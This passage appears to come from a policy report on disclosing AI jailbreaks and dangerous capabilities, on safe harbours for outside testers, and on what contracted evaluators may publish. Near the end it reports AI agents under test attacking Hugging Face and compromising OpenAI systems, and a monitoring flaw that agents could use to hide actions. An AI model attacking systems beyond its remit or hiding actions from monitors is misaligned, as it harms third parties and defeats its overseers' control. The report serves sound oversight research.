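Conference deadlines add to the pressure. The largest AI conferences accept submissions once a year, on a fixed date. If a researcher discovers a jailbreak four weeks before the deadline and gives the company 90 days to fix it, the deadline passes about two months before the 90 days are up. She can submit the paper in confidence, but many authors put a copy online at the same time to establish that they were first. No one knows how often this leads to premature publication.

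If a researcher holds back her paper, publishing a hash of it, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws, would help in a dispute about who was first. But it would not bring her the citations and invitations that come with a widely read paper.

### Publishing to force a fix

Publication also puts pressure on the company, as the study of software vendors' patching records found. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, relies on the threat of publication. It publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, even if no patch exists, and will shorten this to 30 days in 2028, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026).

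Project Zero can make this threat credible because Google employs its researchers and can pay for lawyers. A student who finds a jailbreak has neither advantage, and she may also disagree with the company about how serious it is. FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Gleave, tests models for several developers before release. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable and do not guarantee a fix. An unknown researcher is unlikely to get a better response in private, so she has more to gain from publishing.

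A researcher can apply some of this pressure without publishing a working jailbreak. She can name the model, describe the kind of harmful help it gave and say when she told the company. But if she withholds the prompts, the company can say she is exaggerating.

Legal threats may also silence some researchers and convince others that private reporting is pointless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who published six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, and present the case as a warning about companies that threaten researchers or break promises made in good faith.

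### Documented reprisals and reported fear

Account suspensions are the best-documented reprisal. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They gave details of only one case, to protect the other researchers' anonymity. The artist Reid Southen had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without explanation. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars. But he was investigating copyright, and Midjourney was the company that suspended accounts most often, so his case is weak evidence of how a developer would treat someone who reported a biological jailbreak.

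Lawsuits against people testing AI models are harder to find. Longpre and colleagues cite older legal action against security researchers, but the reprisals they document against AI testers are suspensions. Their closest example is OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by The New York Times, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a wealthy opponent that had sued first, but other researchers could still read the argument as a warning.

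A sceptic can reasonably conclude that the legal danger is exaggerated. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy loosely. The court decisions since 2020 favour researchers. People also post jailbreaks on X under their own names or well-known pseudonyms. A developer that sued a good-faith researcher would draw attention to the flaw she had found.

But the number of lawsuits does not measure how many people never ran a test or never reported a result. A university lawyer may advise against a project because the law is unclear, and that advice will not appear in any court record. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose less dangerous topics, or shared findings only with close contacts, because they were unsure what companies would tolerate.

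Their evidence comes from informal conversations with each other and with colleagues. They admit that this leaves out anyone the risk deterred completely, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But they were also campaigning for legal protection and may have remembered the worst cases best.

The best-known survey of such fears concerns software security. A working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration questioned several hundred security researchers and published the results in 2016. About 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet more than nine in ten said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, and those who went public instead had usually been frustrated by poor communication.

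The respondents volunteered, and the survey predates both the Justice Department's policy and today's chatbots. Still, it suggests that many people report flaws despite their fear, and that a prompt answer from the company may prevent more premature publication than a legal promise would. A prompt answer doesn't help a researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. She knows exactly what she may not say, even if the company is friendly and would otherwise be unlikely to sue.

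## Safe harbours for good-faith testing by outsiders

Many companies offer a safe harbour to people who look for ordinary software flaws. Since 2024, several groups have tried to extend this protection to people who test how AI models behave.

### What a safe harbour has to settle

Whoever writes a safe harbour has to decide several things:

- Whom it protects. It can cover anyone who behaves in a certain way, or only people whom the company has approved.
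- Which tests it allows. A narrow version covers attempts to break into accounts or servers. A broad one also covers asking a model for answers that the usage policy forbids.
- What the researcher must do. She normally has to avoid harm, leave other people's data alone, report what she finds to the company and wait before she publishes.
- What the company gives up. It can promise not to sue, not to close the researcher's account, or both.
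- Who judges whether she acted in good faith. If the company alone decides, it can withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrasses it.

A company can make promises only for itself. Prosecutors, other developers and anyone else whom the test affects can still act against the researcher.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues split the protection into two commitments, because a promise not to sue does not stop a company from closing an account.

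Under the legal safe harbour, the company treats good-faith research as authorised access under anti-hacking law and does not bring legal claims against researchers for bypassing technical locks. It also waives the parts of its terms that forbid the tests. If someone else sues a researcher, the company makes it known that she acted in good faith. The safe harbour covers research into any behaviour of the system, including outputs that the usage policy prohibits.

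In return, the researcher tests only the systems the policy names, reports vulnerabilities promptly, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would break the law. If she comes across other people's data, she must stop, report it and delete her copies.

The legal safe harbour depends on what the researcher did, so she doesn't need approval beforehand. If a dispute arises, she has to justify her conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the company should not have sole discretion to judge that conduct. Their legal safe harbour covers only civil claims. Protection from prosecution would need a law, or at least a policy statement from prosecutors.

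The technical safe harbour is harder to build, because a company's monitoring system sees the same forbidden questions from a researcher and from someone planning an attack. Longpre and colleagues offer two ways of telling them apart:

- A university or non-profit organisation reviews researchers before they start. Each organisation gets its own access keys, so the company can trace any misuse to it, and the organisation is responsible for that misuse. Meta already shares social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way.
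- The company reviews suspensions after they happen. It explains its decisions, offers an appeal and restores the accounts of people who were doing good-faith research.

If a company reviews researchers in advance, they keep their access throughout, but the company could choose only a few friendly partners. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues they had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Appeals are open to more people, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

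*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, proposes that companies accept reports about all kinds of flaws and protect the people who send them. It also calls for standard report forms, shared rules of conduct for researchers, and a way to pass a report to every developer it affects. The FLARE-AI reporting tool came out of this work. In a survey for the tool, Longpre and colleagues found that only three of 12 existing reporting systems let people report anonymously, so a researcher who distrusts a company's promise of protection often can't withhold her name instead.

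### HackerOne's standard text

Few companies want to draft such a promise from scratch. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the company had asked the Justice Department how the department's policy on security research applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, thought industry should do the groundwork in the meantime.

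A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue a good-faith researcher or report her to anyone. It exempts her from terms of service that would restrict her research, and it will confirm her good faith if a third party sues her. The statement protects testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broader than the Justice Department's "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher may fall outside the definition of good faith if she copies the model to build a competing product or withholds her findings until the company pays.

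The statement sets no disclosure window and contains no promise about accounts. The exemption from the terms gives a suspended researcher a good argument, but the company has not committed to restoring her access or hearing an appeal.

The statement also leaves open who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. In separate guidance, HackerOne advises the company not to decide alone, but to try to agree with the tester and look to common research practice if they cannot. This guidance is sensible, but it is unclear whether a company that adopts the statement must follow it.

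HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for software research to new customers by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do get a badge on their programme page, so researchers can check for it before they start testing. HackerOne's announcement names no adopters. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but a company can use the platform without adopting the AI safe harbour.

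Companies have a reason to adopt it. Some privacy laws require companies to report unauthorised access to personal data, and HackerOne points out that authorising the research beforehand may help to show that no unauthorised access took place.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

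Its safety chapter commits developers of the most advanced models to give independent external evaluators free access for testing after release. Developers also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. The ban on technical retaliation covers account suspensions, which HackerOne's statement does not rule out.

Evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal, such as not misusing personal data or creating a serious risk to public safety. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. The developer can insist on a longer delay in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would materially increase the risk.

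The code's weakness is the limited coverage of its safe-harbour clause. Developers publish criteria and choose among the evaluators who apply, so someone who tests a model through her own account without applying cannot count on the clause.

### Proposals for statute

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, wanted the US Congress to write the protection into law. One bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, already contained a safe harbour for research on social media, and they proposed extending it to generative AI. They also drafted an amendment that would widen a Defense Department reward programme to cover unsafe model behaviour as well as security flaws. That programme covers only models the department is bringing into its own work.

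Researchers failed to win the copyright exemption in 2024, even though the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported it. Klyman and colleagues had warned that the exemption would not be enough, because researchers would still face liability under anti-hacking law.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe-harbour law that would protect testing under published rules from both legal claims and account suspensions. Researchers would be protected only if they could show that they met the conditions. Before any law passes, companies could offer much the same protection by contract, by publishing permission to test, a place to report many kinds of harm and a promise not to retaliate.

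The table compares these versions with OpenAI's rules, which the next part describes.

| Version | Whom it protects | What the company gives up | When the researcher may publish | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Anyone who follows the rules | Lawsuits and account bans | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | A court if necessary, not the company alone |
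| HackerOne | Anyone who tests an adopter's system and reports to the adopter | Lawsuits and reporting the researcher, with no promise about accounts | No period set | Both sides should agree, according to separate guidance |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators whom the developer accepts | Legal and technical retaliation | Normally within 30 business days of telling the developer | The code lists conditions |
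| Law proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Anyone who meets the law's conditions | Legal claims and account bans | According to the published rules | Someone other than the company could decide afterwards |
| OpenAI | Anyone who follows its rules | It promises a safe harbour for research on model behaviour | When OpenAI permits it, which it aims to do within 90 days | OpenAI withholds protection if it sees threats or extortion |

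### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Terms published since then still leave gaps.

OpenAI's general disclosure page refers researchers to its bug bounty rules. As of November 2025, those rules excluded jailbreaks from rewards and from the bounty's reporting channel. OpenAI still promised safe harbour for research on "model issues", which it asked people to report through a separate form, so a researcher can have legal protection for work on a jailbreak without being paid for it.

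OpenAI's rules also require a researcher to keep vulnerability details confidential until the company's security team authorises their release. OpenAI aims to do this within 90 days, but there is no date after which she may publish without permission. The rules also require disclosure to be unconditional and deny protection to people who use threats. A researcher who announces from the start that she will publish in 90 days might worry that OpenAI will treat this as a threat.

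In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public programme that rewards people for reporting safety problems, such as hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). The programme excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI handles jailbreaks involving biological risks in private programmes. The public programme may still reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm, if OpenAI can take a distinct step to fix them.

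In its disclosure policy, quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. They should not tell the public or a third party that a vulnerability even exists without notice from the company. Their tests must have the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and go no further than needed to prove it. Anthropic's separate channel for cyber jailbreaks, described earlier, is more permissive because it lets finders tell other developers.

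Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, and its reward programme accepts three of them. Reports in the fourth category, forbidden content, go to other channels, according to Longpre and colleagues. Google's legal promise in 2024 covered only traditional security research, so a virologist whose finding consists entirely of forbidden content falls in the least protected part of Google's system.

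A company can also permit a test without protecting the tester. In 2024 Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed adversarial attacks on its system if people disclosed the results properly, but did not explicitly promise them legal protection, according to a post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. GitHub goes further for software by promising not to notify the police about accidental or good-faith violations of its policy, and to share a researcher's identity only with her written permission. None of the safe harbours for AI clearly covers accidents, although a model can easily give a more dangerous answer than the tester asked for.

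### A biological finding under each version

Suppose a virologist with an ordinary subscription asks a released model 40 questions about laboratory work with a dangerous virus, without using a jailbreak. The model solves problems she would expect only an experienced specialist to solve. She does not know whether the developer is aware of this ability.

The 2024 proposal allows her test because it covers any output that the usage policy forbids. She reports to the developer at once and can normally publish after about 90 days. If the developer's monitoring system closed her account on the tenth question, the developer should restore it. But the proposal has no clear exception letting her warn a government health agency during those 90 days. It also does not bind prosecutors.

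The 2025 work would help the tester most if she found the same ability in three companies' models, because she could send one standard report to all of them. Each company would still have to make its own legal promise.

HackerOne's safe harbour protects the tester only if the developer has adopted it and her work fits its definition of good-faith testing. If the developer measured the ability she found before release and accepted the risk, it could argue that she found neither a flaw nor an unintended outcome. The definition also requires her to use the results mainly for the safety of the system or its users, but a biological attack would mostly harm people who have never used the model. A reasonable company would overlook both points, but she cannot be sure of that in advance.

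Under the EU code, an outside tester would have to apply as an evaluator before asking the model her first question. Once accepted, she could normally publish after about six weeks. The exception for findings that increase the risk could easily cover her questions and the model's answers. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a statement that the ability exists, though the developer may disagree.

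If the model is OpenAI's, she might try its biological reward programme, but OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks under that programme, and she has not used one. The public safety programme does not suit her finding well either, because no single step will remove a model's knowledge of virology. Her remaining option is the form for reporting model behaviour, which comes with a promise of safe harbour but no fixed date for publication.

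She therefore has someone to report to under most versions, and some protection from a lawsuit, but no clear permission to warn anyone outside the company early.

### Why rules written for software fit biology badly

Someone who reports a software flaw gives up most of its value, because the company can then patch it. But someone who has obtained a laboratory procedure from a model could report the finding promptly, meet every condition of the safe harbour and still have a working procedure. Prompt reporting is therefore good evidence that a software researcher is harmless, but weaker evidence that a biology researcher is.

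The rule that a tester should do no more than she needs to prove a flaw also causes a problem because a dangerous capability takes more testing to prove than a security flaw. One successful break-in proves that a server is vulnerable, but a single good answer about a virus proves very little, since the model may have repeated a textbook or guessed. To show a serious capability, the virologist has to ask many questions and preferably compare the results with what people can do using a search engine. A better study therefore leaves her with more hazardous material and makes her account look more like an attacker's.

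The evidence can also be dangerous to send. Longpre and colleagues faced a version of this problem with child sexual abuse images, which may be illegal to possess even as proof. Their reporting tool starts with a question about such images and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. It has no similar safeguard for hazardous biology, although it can send one report to many recipients at once. The virologist would have to decide for herself to leave the answers out.

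She also needs more than one disclosure date. She could tell health authorities immediately, tell the public after a fixed period that the capability exists, and give the questions and answers only to reviewers who can store them safely. None of the versions described here sets separate dates, although the EU code's exception leaves room for them. Such a rule would also give the developer less reason to object to publication, since its strongest argument is against releasing the answers.

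Some of the risk depends on how an outside tester designs her test. She can often ask about a harmless organism that takes similar skills to work with, as researchers do in uplift studies. A safe harbour could require this wherever it would answer the question equally well. The results would be less convincing, because a model that answers questions about a harmless virus may refuse the same questions about a dangerous one.

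### Objections

Critics of safe harbours worry that people who want to cause harm will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on conduct, so someone who hides results or uses them for an attack is not protected. Illegal acts stay illegal, and the company can keep its safeguards switched on. This is a good answer as far as lawsuits are concerned, because the prospect of a claim for breach of contract is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack anyway.

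Klyman and colleagues go further and say that safety testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong for biology. Many people who might misuse an answer are less capable than a foreign government, and a protected tester can still leak what she collected or store it carelessly.

Account bans are harder to handle because a company may need to cut off a dangerous user within minutes. Suppose a monitoring system flags 1,000 accounts in a month for hazardous biology, and ten of them belong to safety researchers. If the company spares everyone who claims to be doing research, the other 990 can keep their accounts by making the same claim. If it suspends all of them and hears appeals, it stops the abuse but interrupts ten legitimate projects. Registering researchers in advance avoids both problems but excludes those who have no institution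 to vouch for them.

For biological tests, that drawback is probably worth accepting. A university that already handles dangerous viruses can check a researcher's background and keep her data secure, which a company can't do by reading chat logs. For most other tests, an appeal is enough, because the company can fix what the researcher found and the knowledge that remains is less dangerous. The reviewer's independence matters in both cases, because a company could otherwise refuse access to its critics by calling them unsafe.

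The last objection, from people who favour protection but doubt voluntary promises, is that a company can change its terms whenever it likes. HackerOne's statement covers only research reported while the company's programme is active, so a researcher who spends six months on a careful study could find the programme closed when she finishes. To limit this risk, HackerOne says that a company may not remove protection retroactively, and that only HackerOne's staff can switch off the AI version once a company has enabled it. A researcher can also save a dated copy of the terms to help show that the company had authorised her test when she ran it.

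In July 2023 leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later Klyman and colleagues judged that few had kept the pledge. Several companies told the researchers that they would not change their policies until a government made them. The researchers also describe many legal teams as unwilling to take a risk that no law requires.

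A company gives up little by declining to sue, because developers seem to have rarely sued people for testing their models. It gives up more by accepting a fixed publication date or letting someone else review its bans. These two terms would also help the virologist most, and they are the ones a legislature would most need to impose.

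## Trade secrets and what contracted evaluators may publish

A contracted evaluator does not need a safe harbour, because the developer has agreed to the tests. The evaluator can often use a model before release and with the safeguards removed, so it may find a dangerous capability months before an outside researcher could. In return, it accepts limits on what it may publish. Developers justify most of these limits as protection for trade secrets.

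### What makes information a trade secret

US federal law and European Union law define a trade secret in nearly the same way. The information has to meet three conditions:

- Competitors do not generally know it and cannot easily work it out by lawful means.
- It has economic value because they do not know it.
- Its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

No office registers trade secrets. A company treats information as secret, and a court usually considers whether the information is a trade secret only if the company sues someone for taking or revealing it. A competitor that discovers the same technique independently, or works it out by studying a product it has bought, may use it.

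Publishing a trade secret destroys the owner's property right in it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to keep it loses that right. If an evaluator breaks its contract and publishes a training technique, the developer can sue for damages, but competitors will still know the technique. A small non-profit evaluator also couldn't pay the damages for a secret worth billions of dollars.

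Companies therefore have a reason to keep more secret than they need to. Suppose a company lawyer thinks that one paragraph of an evaluator's report has a 1% chance of revealing something worth $50 million. The expected loss from publishing it is $500,000, and the company gains almost nothing because the benefit goes to the public. She removes the paragraph, although 99 out of 100 such paragraphs would have cost the company nothing.

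The requirement to take reasonable steps to keep information secret makes companies more cautious still. If a company has to defend a trade secret in court, its opponent will look for signs of carelessness, such as reports released without review. But a company can, without losing its trade secrets, show them to an evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement and let the evaluator publish conclusions that don't reveal them.

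### Which parts of a finding contain secrets

Evidence of a dangerous capability is most likely to contain trade secrets when it describes how the developer built the model or got the best performance out of it.

| Part of the finding | What a competitor could gain | Why a reader might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and other parts of the test set-up | Ways to make its own model perform better | To judge whether the testers tried hard enough |
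| Training data and methods | A recipe it could copy | To judge whether other models will have the same ability |
| Computing power used | An idea of the developer's costs and efficiency | To estimate what an attack would cost |
| The existence and abilities of an unreleased model | Advance notice of a product | To prepare before the release |
| A score on a test | Very little once the model is on sale | To compare the model with others and with human experts |
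| A pass or fail, or a finding that the risk is high | No technique it could copy | To decide what precautions to take |

A score or a finding of risk can have commercial value before a model is released, because competitors can learn from it what is achievable and it may influence investors. That value mostly disappears once the model is on sale and anyone can measure its abilities. So a company has a reasonable case for delaying publication of a score, but a much weaker one for withholding it permanently.

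The set-up and the training data are harder to deal with, because a detail needed to judge the risk can also be valuable to a competitor. In October 2026 a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

### What evaluators agree to

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Few other such terms are public.

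The confidentiality clause covers far more than trade secrets. It covers the evaluator's own work, the terms of the contract, everything an unreleased model produces, and almost anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business or technology. A finding that an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack is therefore confidential, even if it would be useless to a competitor.

This clause may matter most for the tests best able to reveal dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gave the organisations that tested GPT-5 for cyber and biological capabilities some versions with fewer safeguards. The definition of an unreleased model includes individual versions and snapshots. Read literally, the clause therefore keeps results from such a version confidential even after OpenAI releases the ordinary version, unless OpenAI approves publication.

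Under one of the excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, but the evaluator must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. If open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months, a warning delayed by two years comes too late to help anyone prepare.

Before publishing, the evaluator must submit its text to OpenAI and get written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy can improve a report, since evaluators make mistakes, but it can also give a company grounds to hold up a conclusion it disputes. None of the excerpts sets a deadline for OpenAI's answer. The company has approved critical work before, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular as examples of work published after review.

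A company can also approve individual facts for publication instead of a whole text. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This gives a company a say over its secrets but less influence over how the evaluator interprets the facts.

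If a company removes something from a report, the evaluator's right to say so is important, because otherwise readers can't tell that the report is incomplete. A reader who sees "the developer removed two figures here" knows that evidence is missing and can ask why.

Some contracts also provide for attestation, in which the company formally confirms a fact. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team skipped a biological test. The evaluator may be unable to publish this until the company attests to it, which protects the company from misunderstandings and gossip. But the company could suppress a true statement by refusing to confirm it, unless the contract lets the evaluator report the refusal.

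The excerpts from OpenAI's contracts let an evaluator disclose information when a law or a court requires it, if OpenAI has a chance to take part in the proceedings. They contain no permission to warn a health agency or an electricity company voluntarily. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the full contracts may permit such warnings.

### The next invitation

Even an evaluator that is free to publish may want the company to invite it back. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and says no payment depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free model access and usage from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes one incentive to please the company, but the evaluator still can't do the work without access.

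Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A company can therefore influence what evaluators publish without threatening them.

Anthropic has proposed a legal framework that would require developers of the most advanced models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient one. If developers no longer choose their evaluators, an evaluator has less to lose by publishing a harsh report.

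### Two reports from the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. In their report, the three were unusually open about the conditions under which they wrote it.

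*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited the investigators back in early August to clarify how it had compiled the data, and again in mid-August to give them a more complete set of transcripts, because they had pointed out gaps. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI set the scope as seven questions and events up to 13 July, although the agents compromised some of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

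OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information, and it used this right in several ways:

- It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. The private report had contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.
- It removed some figures, including details about the size of the experiments.
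- It removed some information about how it had trained and used the model behind about 95% of the agents.

In each case, the reason was intellectual property. The last omission is probably the most serious for a reader who wants to know whether other models would behave the same way, but it also comes closest to a real trade secret.

The investigators state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention it in the text, they could have changed this statement to alert readers. Other evaluators could copy this simple device, because it reveals no secret and is hard for a company to object to.

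The statement covers only redactions, but OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they say that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They say these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but that they stand by their claims and conclusions.

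Readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. The admission is still valuable, since evaluators under similar pressure could easily have said nothing. It also shows why contracts alone cannot make an evaluator independent. Wijk and colleagues worried about their own access, but also that the public would learn less if companies stopped inviting investigators. An evaluator with full editorial control could have the same worry.

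A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on an online forum argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism describes OpenAI's power fairly, but OpenAI's influence did not keep the main conclusions out of the report. The published findings were embarrassing for OpenAI and included an estimate that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

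The same two organisations accepted stricter terms for another project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, they tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so.

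OpenAI had a good security reason to keep the details private until it had fixed the vulnerabilities. It says it has now fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this. Security also doesn't explain why the evaluators could not tell readers whether anything was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### What the companies promised and then negotiated

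In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every developer of the most advanced AI give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents and verify that the company follows its own safety practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised his company would do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

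Evaluators quickly tried to pin down what these promises should mean. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, they listed five conditions:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.
- A company should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
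- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, evidence, access and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for stated reasons, such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, and within a time limit.
- The company should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions. This includes lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that they will not lose over such conclusions.
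- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior risk staff, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the letter by October. Its proposals would limit how long a company has to make redactions and what reasons it can give for them. They do not specify who would settle a dispute over whether a passage contains intellectual property. OpenAI gave intellectual property as its reason for redacting parts of the Hugging Face report.

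Reuters then reported that the companies had privately been asking for much more control. According to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed. The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

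Banning evaluators from working for two developers would make leaks less likely. But it would also make it harder for an evaluator to notice that two developers' models have the same dangerous capability, and few organisations have the expertise to replace an evaluator that already works for another developer.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions.

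Reuters' sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic's approval of reports by new evaluators is a form of editorial control. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 require written approval before any publication. OpenAI's account of its standard practice differs from those excerpts and from the terms of the monitoring project that summer.

Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. Anthropic could claim the right to approve Faculty's reports if it treats Faculty as a new evaluator, which would go against Amodei's promise. Choosing Faculty may also conflict with the evaluators' condition about other business, because Accenture and Anthropic announced a commercial partnership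 in December 2025.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, who will mainly study whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work, rather than test for cyber or biological capabilities. The agreements still matter here because OpenAI may offer similar terms to evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities. The table draws on press reports and on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

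| Evaluator | What it will study | What it may publish | Reported limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations, after redaction | Agreed topics, models and periods, and only staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards | Findings, after redaction | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
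| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Findings, after redaction | Models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access", which the announcement does not define |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, and it can say if OpenAI declines to attest. OpenAI also lets Apollo publicly explain the terms and limits of its work, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori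 di Apollo Research* notes.

These terms are better for readers than those of the monitoring project, because readers will be able to see where evidence is missing. But suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's training rewards deception, and OpenAI removes the supporting data as confidential. OpenAI could then call the conclusion unsupported, and Apollo could not publish the data to defend it. An independent expert allowed to read both the full and redacted versions could settle the dispute, but the published terms do not mention one.

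Most critics objected to the narrow access. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. If an employee without approval contacts the researchers, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

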